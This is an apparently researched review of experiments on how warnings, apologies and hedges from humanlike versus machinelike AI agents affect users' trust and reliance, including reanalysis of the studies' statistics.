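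Users who take an agent's warning about its errors as modesty don't believe it, so they still expect few errors. Users who take it as honesty do believe it and may expect more errors, but they may still trust the agent more overall, perhaps because they mistakenly believe that an agent that has given only a general warning will also tell them whenever it is unsure.

Finally, the warning may provoke resistance. People who are told how to behave sometimes do the opposite to assert their independence, and a humanlike agent may seem to be giving orders when a label on a screen would not. In Scott-Sharoni's trivia and moral-judgement experiments, people followed humanlike agents less, which gives some reason to expect resistance. But the experiments don't show that anyone felt pressured, and people who simply disregarded the agent's opinion would have behaved the same way.

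The table sets out what each prediction implies for a humanlike agent with a warning, compared with the same agent without one.

| Prediction | Errors the user expects | Rated honesty | Reliance | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More credible | Increase | May rise | Falls | Both changes are larger than for a machinelike agent |
| Taken as modesty | Hardly change | May rise | Hardly changes | Users remember the warning but describe it as politeness |
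| Trust through honesty | May increase | Rises | Stays the same or rises | Overall trust rises along with rated honesty |
| Resistance | Hardly change | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or rises | Users say they felt annoyed or pressured |

Resistance could also lead people to stop using an irritating agent. Reliance would then fall, as the first prediction also implies, so researchers would need to ask about annoyance in either case. They would also need to record reliance on right and wrong advice separately, as with any general warning.

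To tell the predictions apart, an experiment needs at least four groups: one for each combination of agent (humanlike or machinelike) and message (warning or no warning). Comparing only the two groups that receive the warning could give the wrong answer. Suppose that without the warning, people accept 70% of wrong advice from a humanlike agent and 60% from a machinelike one, and that the warning lowers these figures to 60% and 55%. People who are warned still accept more wrong advice from the humanlike agent, even though the warning lowered its figure by 10 percentage points and the machinelike agent's by only 5.

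Even if the warning lowers trust in both agents equally, it may affect decisions differently. Suppose users are right 75% of the time alone and begin with a P_trust of 0.90 for the humanlike agent and 0.82 for the machinelike one. A warning that lowers both by 0.10 leaves them at 0.80 and 0.72. Only the machinelike agent falls below 0.75, so users stop relying on it but still rely on the humanlike one. If users were equally ready to believe both agents, the humanlike one would need a stronger warning to produce the same change in behaviour.

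## Experiments in which humanlike and machinelike agents give the warning

In an experiment reported in the *HCI International 2022* conference proceedings, Jensen and Khan had people work with an automated agent that became less accurate as the task went on. The agent appeared as either a computer or an avatar, and after each round it gave a warning, an apology or no message.

Jensen and Khan expected the warning to bring people's reliance closer to the agent's real ability, and to make the agent seem more honest and well-meaning towards them. They also expected the avatar's messages to have more influence than the computer's, because designers of conversational characters argue that people take in a message more easily when it is delivered as a person would deliver it. By this reasoning, a warning from the avatar would do more good, but an apology would do more harm, because it would raise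 people's hopes of an agent that was getting worse.

### Two agents that differed less than planned

A photograph of a person and a crude drawing of a computer differ in realism as well as in humanlikeness. To vary humanlikeness alone, Jensen and Khan first asked 58 people to rate nine images on both qualities. They chose a computer and an avatar that de Visser and colleagues had used in *Almost Human*. The two were about equally unrealistic, but the avatar scored 4.6 for humanlikeness and the computer 2.1. A photograph of a person scored 6.3.

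The main experiment had 225 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After working with the agent, they rated the avatar 5.1 for humanlikeness and the computer 3.9, a gap about half as wide as before. On a second questionnaire, the two agents did not differ significantly. The change may partly reflect different raters and questions that now referred to "the agent" instead of the image. But the design probably contributed too, because both agents greeted participants, introduced themselves as "I" and offered to help. The experiment therefore compared a humanlike agent with one that was only somewhat less humanlike, which made any effect of humanlikeness harder to find.

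Humanlikeness ratings did not differ significantly between people who had received warnings, apologies or nothing. There was therefore no clear sign that admitting a weakness made the computer seem more human, which would have made the comparison even less clear.

### The task and the messages

In each of five two-minute rounds, participants had 20 pictures of vehicles to classify as dangerous or not dangerous, depending on whether there were numbers on the roof. Before each round, they chose how many pictures to give the agent, and they classified the rest themselves. The agent's accuracy fell from 90% in the first round to 60% in the last, and the screen showed its accuracy while it worked.

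Participants' scores depended only on how close the number they handed over was to a target that Jensen and Khan had fixed in advance, although participants believed that their scores depended on speed and accuracy. The target was 15 in the first round and fell by two each round, to 7 in the last. This gave the researchers a clear standard for appropriate reliance, but it was the same for everyone, however fast or accurate they were at the task. Everyone received $4, and the ten highest scorers received another $10.

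After each round, the agent in the apology groups said, "I am sorry that I was unable to classify X images," with the actual number in place of X. In the warning groups, it gave the same apology and added a warning, which was correct every time: "In the next round, poor image quality may further reduce my accuracy."

Both messages included an apology, so comparing the groups that received them isolates the effect of the warning sentence. Comparing the warned groups with those that received no message measures the combined effect of the apology and the warning. Jensen and Khan themselves expected apologies to make people hope for better performance, which would work against the warning that followed.

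### A small and uncertain effect on reliance

The table gives averages for all participants, calculated from Jensen and Khan's figures for how far people were from the best number in each round.

| Round | Best number to hand over | Average number handed over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12.1 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 13 | 12.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 11 | 11.7 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 9 | 11.4 | +2.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 11.5 | +4.5 |

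People handed over about 12 pictures regardless of the agent's accuracy. They relied on it too little at the start and far too much at the end, as participants had in the earlier experiment with the same kind of task, even though they could watch its accuracy fall. Jensen and Khan suspect that participants cared more about finishing quickly than about the bonus, and handing over more pictures left fewer to do by hand.

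Over the whole game, warned participants handed over an average of 0.13 pictures more than the best number, compared with 0.99 for those who received only an apology and 1.12 for those who received no message. The warning may have led people to keep about one more picture per round, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.125).

Jensen and Khan nonetheless describe the warned participants' advantage as marginally significant, with p-values of 0.097 against the apology and 0.065 against no message. They say these come from Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons, but they match what uncorrected comparisons of the published averages would give. With the correction, the p-values would be roughly 0.2 and 0.15, which is weak evidence that the warning affected reliance.

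Another problem with the measure is that too little reliance in one round can cancel out too much in another. Someone who handed over 11 pictures every time would average exactly zero, the ideal score, despite missing the best number by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 pictures. A person who adjusted fully to the agent's decline but always handed over one picture too many would average +1 and appear worse. The warned groups' average of 0.13 therefore shows that they handed over fewer pictures, but not that they adjusted better as the agent got worse. Jensen and Khan do not compare the participants' scores, which would have shown this adjustment directly because they depended on the distance from the best number in each round.

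The averages also include the first round, when nobody had yet received a message. If the groups started level, the warned participants' reduction in the other four rounds was about 1.1 to 1.2 pictures, slightly larger than in the averages. Otherwise, part of the difference had nothing to do with the warning. An effect of the warning should have appeared only from the second round, but the gap between the groups did not change significantly from round to round. Comparing each person's later choices with their first would have accounted for any difference at the start and made the experiment more sensitive.

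### Many people missed the warning

After the game, Jensen and Khan asked participants what the agent's messages had said. Only about 38% of the warned participants chose the correct answer, that the agent's performance might get worse. This was more than in the other groups, so some people did take in the warning. But most of the warned participants did not identify its main point, even though they had read nearly the same sentence after every round.

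Even fewer seem to have believed the warning. About 45% of warned participants said they had expected the agent to improve as the game progressed, and answers did not differ significantly between the groups. People have to notice, understand and believe a warning before they act on it, and many participants had not done all three by the time they decided how many pictures to hand over.

The wording may be partly to blame. The apology came first, and readers had to infer from "may further reduce" that the agent had already become less accurate. Jensen and Khan recommend testing the messages on people beforehand, as they did with the images. They also note that the warning message was longer than the apology, which could have made people pay closer attention regardless of its content.

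The robot game run by Perkins and colleagues suggests that wording could matter a lot. The warning that led players to turn down good results was much blunter: "I am not going to be able to accurately identify targets next round." In another version, the robot was doing badly but apologised and promised to do better, and acceptance rose from 10 to 18. Both messages moved people in the wrong direction, even without a face to deliver them. The samples were small, and players had to accept or reject all of the robot's findings at once, so even a modest loss of confidence could reverse a decision. In Jensen and Khan's task, the same loss might change the number handed over by only one or two.

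### Testing for an interaction

Suppose that H is the average number of pictures people hand over to the humanlike agent and M is the number they hand over to the machinelike one, with a 1 for groups that receive a warning and a 0 for groups that don't. The effect of humanlikeness on the warning is then

(H₁ − H₀) − (M₁ − M₀)

The interaction is the difference between the avatar's effect on reliance, relative to the computer, with a warning and without one. It is zero if the two effects are the same. If the warning lowers reliance by two for the avatar and by one for the computer, the interaction is −1.

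Jensen and Khan found no significant interaction in the number of pictures handed over, and no significant overall difference between the avatar and the computer. They don't report the size of the interaction, so their result doesn't rule out one large enough to matter. They also don't report calculating how many participants they needed to detect one.

The average number of pictures each person handed over varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 across people, and the groups had between 32 and 42 members. A rough calculation from these published figures gives the estimate of the interaction a standard error of about one picture. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction, the interaction would have had to be about three pictures, which is three times the warning's estimated effect.

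Suppose the warning really lowered the number by one picture on average. If the reduction was two pictures when the avatar gave the warning and none when the computer did, the experiment would have had about an even chance of detecting the difference. If the reductions were 1.5 and 0.5, the warning would be three times as effective coming from the avatar, but the experiment would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller difference, it would have needed about 1,300 people in four groups.

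Besides recruiting more participants, researchers could use a warning that most people notice, which would probably have a larger effect and so leave more room for the agent's appearance to change it. Subtracting each person's first-round choice would also remove some of the variation in how much people habitually hand over.

### Honesty, ability and goodwill

Jensen and Khan also asked participants to rate the agent's ability, its integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles, such as honesty) and its benevolence towards them. Warned participants rated its integrity 5.65, compared with 5.36 for those who received only an apology and 5.15 for those who received no message. A single trust score could not have shown this result for integrity.

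Jensen and Khan conclude that a warning can improve some parts of trust while lowering others. This is plausible, but their evidence supports only the first part of this conclusion. Rated ability did not differ significantly between groups, so there is no clear sign that the warning lowered it. Rated integrity differed significantly only between the warned groups and those with no message. Part of that difference may have come from the apology, since the warning sentence itself added only 0.29 points, which could easily be chance.

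The agent's appearance may have changed how people judged it for giving a warning. Warned participants rated the avatar lower than the computer on both ability (5.04 against 5.66) and benevolence (5.05 against 5.68). The tests of whether appearance changed the effect of the messages fell just short of significance (p = 0.073 for ability and p = 0.064 for benevolence). These results came from a follow-up analysis, and a new experiment would be needed to confirm them.

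If the differences are real, the lower ability rating could mean that people took the avatar's warning more seriously, as Jensen and Khan had predicted. But that doesn't explain why the avatar also seemed less benevolent. Jensen and Khan suggest that people were impressed that a simple machine could foresee its own failures, and so rated the computer higher on both qualities. That would be a problem for designers, because a warning that makes a system seem competent may encourage people to rely on it.

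People also disagreed much more about the ability of the avatar that gave a warning than about that of the computer that gave one. The standard deviation of the ability ratings was 1.53 for the avatar and 0.70 for the computer. Some people may have found the avatar's admissions irritating while others found them helpful. An average can't show such a split, and Jensen and Khan did not ask about irritation.

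### A human voice with and without information

The warning in Jensen and Khan's experiment gave participants little new information, because the screen already displayed the agent's falling accuracy. Carter and colleagues would not expect a humanlike face to make such a message more effective. They argue, based on their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, that human cues improve trust calibration only if the cues convey useful information about the situation and that information helps people predict failures.

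In the model, trust is a person's confidence that they can predict when a system will make errors. It grows each time the system does what the person expected and shrinks each time the system surprises them. People can therefore trust two systems differently even if both are right 90% of the time. If one fails only in fog, its users soon learn to expect those failures, but if the other fails without any visible pattern, every error surprises its users and their trust in it is brittle.

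A good warning increases trust under this definition because it makes a failure predictable. Someone who knows that a system always fails in fog trusts it fully in Carter and colleagues' sense, even though, in the ordinary sense, they don't trust it in fog at all. This helps explain why people might gain confidence in an agent that warns them accurately while relying less on its doubtful answers. "Improved trust" in Carter and colleagues' paper is therefore not the opposite of the trust dampening that Jensen and Khan wanted.

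The model predicts that a warning will help whether it is a voice, a face or a light. The only advantage of a human cue would be that people already know what it means.

In the ship-classification experiment, the random voice made SAM, the automated adviser, sound human but gave no information about its accuracy. The informative voice also sounded human, and it marked the wrong part of an answer with a rising, doubtful tone. Only the informative voice helped, as the model predicts.

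The random voice was an imperfect match for the informative one. In each of its 96 answers, SAM stated a ship's type and heading. The random voice always used a rising tone for one and a falling tone for the other, so it sounded unsure about part of every answer, while the informative voice sounded unsure only about the 48 that were wrong. Students may have rated the random voice poorly because it kept sounding doubtful for no reason. This can't explain the whole result, because the informative voice also did better than the monotone, which never sounded doubtful.

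The informative voice warned students of an error and also indicated which part of the answer was wrong. There were only two types of ship, so when the rising tone fell on the type, a student who had learned the code knew that the other type was correct. This applied to half of SAM's errors. Few real systems could give users this much information, and if one could, it would do better to correct its answer.

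Students could also have discovered without the voice that the weather and a ship's distance predicted every one of SAM's errors. SAM failed in fog and half the time in haze, and it was right on two thirds of nearby ships but only a third of distant ones. These figures fit together only if, in haze, SAM was right on every nearby ship and wrong on every distant one.

Students who heard the monotone or the random voice could use the pictures to refine their predictions. Carter and colleagues had thought these students had no way to do so, and had therefore expected them not to improve over time. But the informative voice still improved students' choices about which answers to accept, which it could not have done if students with the other voices had made full use of the pictures. A warning attached to the case itself evidently helped people with a pattern that they could have seen but did not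 fully use.

The experiment also comes close to testing whether humanlikeness changes the effect of a warning, because half of the students who heard the informative voice saw the humanoid and half saw the camera lens. The picture made no detectable difference, but the 98 students were divided among six combinations of picture and voice, so there were only about 16 in each. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only an interaction larger than one standard deviation, and a picture is unlikely to have an effect that large.

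### A cue that depends on the user's behaviour

SAM's informative voice raised doubts about every wrong answer, whether or not the student was about to accept it. Okamura and Yamada instead designed a system that monitors users' behavior and gives a cue only when they seem to be relying on it too much. In their experiment, one of the four cues was humanlike.

Participants guided a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints. At each one, they could let the drone inspect the road for potholes or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. Okamura and Yamada designed the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average. A gauge always showed the drone's current reliability. The researchers recruited participants aged 20 to 69 online, and the reported results cover 116 people.

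The method infers trust from users' choices, so it doesn't need to ask them how much they trust the drone. If someone chooses automatic inspection, the method assumes they think the drone is better at the task than they are. If the drone is worse at that moment, the choice counts as a sign of over-trust. The system gives a cue only if the user makes another such choice within the next two checkpoints. This avoids reacting to a single slip, but it also means that the first mistake never gets a cue.

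The cues were

- a red warning triangle,
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz, meant to convey low confidence,
- a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea", and
- an animated drone with cartoon eyes that expressed its state.

People who received no cue kept over-trusting the drone, although the gauge showed that its reliability had dropped. Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cues significantly affected people's choices. One of the four groups with a cue also had a significantly higher d′ than the group without one, but Okamura and Yamada do not specify which in their summary of the results.

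Even a clear success for the cartoon eyes would be hard to interpret, because the four cues also differed in whether people saw, heard or read them, how easy they were to notice and how clearly they conveyed the problem. The speech balloon arguably sounded more like a person than the animated drone did. To isolate the effect of humanlikeness, the researchers would have needed to deliver the same message with a drone that had eyes and one that didn't. Carter and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an experiment in which a shrugging cartoon character signalled that an automated car was uncertain. Drivers who saw the character trusted the car more, responded faster and calibrated their trust better, but Carter and colleagues attribute this to the information the character gave rather than its human form.

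According to Perkins and colleagues, Okamura and Yamada found in a second paper from 2020 that verbal cues were more effective than audible and visual ones. Users can learn from a sentence what is wrong or what to do, but they have to work out what a triangle or a falling tone means.

The method depends on knowing whether the user or the system is currently better at the task, which Okamura and Yamada could arrange in a simulation. In practice, a system with a wrong estimate of its own reliability would give cues at the wrong times, and one that used a fixed accuracy of 75% for every user would send false alarms to those who were much less accurate. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts whether a cue will have any effect by comparing how likely a user is to rely on the system with and without the cue. A designer could use the same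 comparison to learn whether a humanlike warning changes what a particular user does, without first knowing why.

### Timing and the rival predictions

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect how well a warning works.

| | Jensen and Khan | Carter and colleagues | Okamura and Yamada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was humanlike** | An avatar instead of a computer | A humanoid picture, a varied voice | Cartoon eyes, in one of four cues |
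| **Content of the warning** | Accuracy may fall in the next round | Which part of this answer is doubtful | The user may be making a poor choice |
| **When it came** | Between rounds | With each wrong answer | After repeated over-reliance |
| **Comparison without a warning** | An apology or no message | A monotone or random voice | A reliability gauge alone |
| **What the researchers measured** | Pictures handed over, ratings of the agent | Accuracy in accepting advice, trust, confidence | Choice of automatic or manual inspection, d′ |

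The two more successful warnings came when users were dealing with a particular case. Jensen and Khan's warning came before a whole round, so participants could use it only to decide how many pictures to hand over, not which ones. This probably explains its weak effect better than anything about the two faces. The warning also appeared after every round, and Perkins and colleagues' players had begun to ignore their robot's messages after two rounds. Jensen and Khan's participants may have stopped reading the warning by the end of the game, when over-reliance was greatest.

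In *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023), Maehigashi and colleagues had a social robot with a humanlike body beep just before its performance changed. When a beep came before worse performance, trust fell further once the robot made errors. The beep seems to have made the failure more noticeable. De Visser and colleagues had suggested that lowering expectations in advance could soften the disappointment. A beep contains no explanation or admission, so a spoken warning might still have that effect.

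Jensen and Khan's results slightly support one of the four predictions about humanlike agents, which is that people find their warnings more credible. The avatar that gave the warning received lower ability ratings than the computer that gave it, but there is no evidence that people relied on the avatar less as a result. The rise in rated integrity fits the prediction that a warning makes an agent seem honest. However, under that prediction, reliance should also hold steady or rise, and here it fell slightly, if it changed at all. The avatar's lower benevolence ratings might reflect resistance to its warnings, although no other result suggests this.

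Carter and colleagues' experiment does not clearly favour any of the four, since the humanoid picture made no detectable difference. But it suggests a limit to the prediction that people will dismiss an agent's warning as modesty. SAM's informative voice expressed doubt only when it was wrong, so students had no reason to discount the doubt as politeness. If apparent modesty weakens a humanlike agent's warnings, it should weaken general warnings most and accurate warnings about single cases least.

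Perkins and colleagues report that in Okamura and Yamada's second paper, the speech balloon, which criticised the user's choice and not the drone's ability, worked better than a triangle or a tone. This result bears on the prediction that warnings provoke resistance, because the balloon should have done worse if people strongly resented being corrected by a machine. But the drone had no face when it gave this advice, and people might take the same remark less well from an agent that seemed to be judging them.

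## Chatbots that voice their own uncertainty

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers wrote the warnings and decided when users would see them. A chatbot can write its own if it runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing to produce text. But the same model writes both the answer and the warning, so the warning can be wrong too. The warning also comes in ordinary human phrases. "I'm not sure" is a trust-dampening message because it tells users that an answer may be wrong, and a human cue because it is what a person would say.

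Chatbot users may see three kinds of message about errors. The first is the provider's fixed disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", which is a general warning. The other two are hedges, phrases that soften a particular answer. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") suggests that the evidence is poor or the question is hard, while a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but...") presents the agent as unsure. Both hedges look like warnings about a specific answer, but they are useful as warnings only if the model uses them mostly when it is wrong.

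### Saying more in the disclaimer

Bo and colleagues' fixed disclaimer helped people answer logic questions but did not clearly help them estimate the number of beans in a jar. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller message does better than a one-line notice, which leaves out a lot. Their 500 participants looked at the same five prepared chatbot conversations about health, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four first read cards describing either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models' workings cause them.

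The cards lowered trust by about 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific versions lowered it further. They did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with the disclaimer, confidence with the cards was higher among people who knew more about AI and lower among people who didn't enjoy analytical thinking. The cards also changed how people compared chatbots with search engines for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship.

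The comparison with the standard disclaimer is somewhat unfair because only the people who received the cards had to rate the importance of each one and write down their thoughts. Some of the drop in trust may come from spending time thinking about risks, or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The extra effect of the health-specific cards is better evidence, because all four card groups did the same exercise.

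Zhou and colleagues measured people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but not whether they decided well. Someone who becomes less confident after learning about the risks may have a more accurate view of their own judgement. Still, the result shows that a warning can make people trust chatbots less without making them feel better able to choose when to use one.

### Hedges in medical answers

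Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared impersonal and first-person hedges directly. In September 2023, 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer unaided, and they were free to look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", four of which were wrong. Kim and colleagues had copied these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing with only minor changes.

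One group saw the answers without hedges. The other two groups saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, impersonal for one group and first-person for the other. Kim and colleagues chose at random which questions got a hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the system's | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
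| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence in the system and willingness to use it, and significantly increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. But the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the system, so the experiment does not show that first-person wording is better than impersonal wording at reducing reliance or improving accuracy.

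Random hedges could improve accuracy because the system was right only half of the time, while people who searched for themselves were right 74% of the time. Anything that pushed people towards their own research was therefore likely to help. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had never seen the system.

### Doubt about the agent and doubt about the question

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that the two hedges may work differently. The table below shows the share of the system's answers that people accepted, calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

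| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |

People who saw the impersonal hedge were warier of the answers it was attached to, but they accepted unhedged wrong answers as often as people who saw no hedges. People who saw the first-person hedge were warier of wrong answers, including unhedged ones. They seem to have taken "I'm not sure" as a warning about the system as well as the answer.

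Participants' later explanations fit this reading. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. The spread to unhedged answers could still be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 100 people and Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

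If the effect is real, it counts against the earlier concern that flagging some cases makes people careless about the rest. The first-person group was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By a rough calculation from the table, d′ was about 1.3 for both its hedged and unhedged answers, compared with about 0.8 for people who saw no hedges. The hedges were random, so they couldn't have shown people which answers were wrong, and the most likely explanation is that people in this group checked more. They reported more internet searches for hedged answers than for unhedged ones (34% versus 23%), although the groups did not differ significantly in how much they searched overall.

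First-person hedges did not make the system seem more human; all three groups rated its humanlikeness close to 3 out of 5. "I'm not sure" may therefore have worked because it made clear who was unsure, not because it gave the impression of a humanlike mind. A few participants suspected that the system hedged to seem more human or to avoid blame, which is close to the prediction that users will dismiss an agent's doubts as modesty. Most gave reasons for the hedging that would justify checking the answer.

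### Saying "I" or "the system"

"I'm not sure" uses the first person and attributes the uncertainty to the system, while "It's not clear" does neither. Testing "The system is not sure" as well would separate the effects of these two differences. In a student project at Aalborg University, Argot and others tested certain and uncertain wording in a trivia chatbot, using both "I" and "the system" for each. They found that certain wording made the chatbot seem more competent. With only 24 participants, though, the project could easily have missed a difference between "I" and "the system" in the uncertain wording.

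*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared "I" with "the system" in a much larger sample of 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78. It also compared answers in text alone with answers in text and speech. Adding speech made the system seem more humanlike and its answers seem more accurate. The choice between "I" and "the system" had no consistent effect.

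Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less humanlike, less trustworthy and less accurate than the other generations did. But the human cues did not affect some generations more than others. Baby boomers said they would be more likely to check answers about medication and health disorders, while Generation Z said they would be more likely to check answers about cooking.

Cohn and colleagues' experiment tested how people judge ordinary answers, not warnings, but it suggests that a pronoun alone is a weak human cue. This fits the humanlikeness ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A voice may matter more. If speech makes an answer seem more accurate, people start with more trust when they hear "I'm not sure" than when they read it on a screen, so the spoken warning has to lower their trust further.

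### Replacing the words with numbers or colours

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) followed a similar procedure to Kim and colleagues' study, with medical questions from the same collection, but replaced the hedges with visual displays. The 192 participants saw answers from GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and half of the answers were again wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the most uncertain words. These displays used the model's own uncertainty estimates, unlike Kim and colleagues' hedges, which were random.

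None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Highlighting increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The diagram led people to open links for about 32% of questions instead of 56% and to search the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence.

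Two things could explain why these displays did not help when Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges did. The first is that "I'm not sure" gives readers no detail to examine, so those who want to know more have to look elsewhere, whereas a diagram full of percentages can feel like a check that someone has already done. The second is that the model's estimates were too high. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them unchanged, including cases where the model was confident and wrong, because users of real systems see such estimates too.

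Their experiment therefore isn't a replication of the effect of first-person wording, but it shows that more detail about uncertainty can lead people to check answers less, even when half of them are wrong.

### Watching someone else use a chatbot

*Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, a study by Kellij and Kerstholt from the Dutch research organisation TNO, varied both humanlike language and information about reliability, so it comes closer to testing whether humanlikeness changes the effect of a warning. The 606 Dutch adults in the study watched a video of just under two minutes in which a first responder asks a chatbot about a fire in a building. The chatbot used either humanlike or machinelike language. Before the video, some participants learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability, and others learned that it was about 75% correct. A third group also learned that its messages would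 be in dark blue where it was about 75% certain and light blue where it was about 25% certain.

Neither the language nor the reliability information significantly affected trust, and the two did not interact significantly. What participants said they would do next (send in a team, wait for help or do nothing) did not change significantly either.

The average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are more informative than the verdict of "no significant effect".

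| | No reliability information | "About 75% correct" | The same, with colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike language | 4.97 | 4.73 | 4.81 |
| Machinelike language | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.77 |

Telling people that the chatbot was about 75% correct lowered trust by 0.24 points when it sounded human and by 0.23 when it didn't. The interaction, as defined in the previous section, is therefore −0.01. But if the six groups were about the same size, the data are compatible with an interaction of up to about 0.4 points in either direction. That is larger than the warning's own effect, so the warning might still have worked much better with one kind of language than the other.

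It is also unclear whether the warning lowered trust at all. Kellij and Kerstholt report a p-value of 0.072 for the reliability information, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.04. In a direct comparison, people given no information trusted the chatbot significantly more than people given only the general figure.

There are good reasons to expect a small effect here. Only about half of the people given the general figure remembered getting any information about reliability. The figure may not have surprised them either, because people who hadn't received it put the chatbot's reliability at about 69%. The two styles of language also seemed similarly human, with average ratings of 3.1 and 2.9 out of 5.

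The study has further limits because participants only watched a video, and Kellij and Kerstholt acknowledge some of them. Participants didn't talk to the chatbot, lost nothing if it was wrong and never found out whether it was. The study could therefore measure the trust they reported, but not whether they would rely on the chatbot. The null result is reasonable evidence that a few changes of wording don't greatly alter a spectator's first impression. It provides very little evidence about users who have to decide whether to act on an answer, and none about agents that admit their own weakness, since the 75% figure came from the instructions and not from the chatbot.

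Unexpectedly, among people who saw the humanlike version, those given reliability information remembered fewer details of the fire than those who were not. The machinelike version, which used fewer words, showed no such difference. Kellij and Kerstholt want to see the result replicated before anyone draws strong conclusions from it. If it holds up, warnings from talkative agents could lead people to remember less in emergencies, an effect that trust ratings would not measure.

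### Whether the doubt tracks the errors

Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the overall range is too wide to be chance.

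Participants in Kim and colleagues' study still agreed with over 70% of hedged answers, perhaps because those answers came with an explanation and links. Wording that influences people will mislead them if it bears no relation to the facts. Confident wording can also mislead, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which it increased trust even in wrong answers.

Language models are not good at choosing words to express their uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models hedge little because they prioritize being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. It also describes an experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which models explained their reasoning and stated their confidence. The stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanation was.

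*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the same problem in more recent models. In its puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it among 24 similar ones. In recorded games, the probabilities that the AI assigned to its own actions implied an average confidence of 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one gave more realistic estimates.

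Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The models' estimates became less certain when instructions were vague, as they should. The estimates barely changed when the models could confuse other pieces with the right one, although this raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. The models rarely acted on their uncertainty, asking for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

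To find out what better hedges could achieve, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the game and asked whether they would accept them. People who saw only the AI's original message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell wrong moves from right ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely, and the researchers added a hedge only when the move was wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

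These hedges were perfectly accurate, like the informative voice in Carter and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues then placed the same hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. Between a randomly chosen wrong move and a randomly chosen right one, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Hedges placed this way could do more harm than good, because people deferred to them without making better decisions.

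Kim and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how accurate hedges need to be. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of correct answers by 11.7 percentage points and of wrong answers by 15.2. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average change in the user's accuracy, in percentage points, is

15.2(1 − p) − 11.7p

which is positive only when p is below about 0.57. For the first-person hedge, the two reductions were 3.0 and 8.4 points, so the limit is about 0.74. This leaves out any effect on other answers, and the estimates behind it are imprecise. But it shows why a hedge that helps with a poor system can do harm with a good one.

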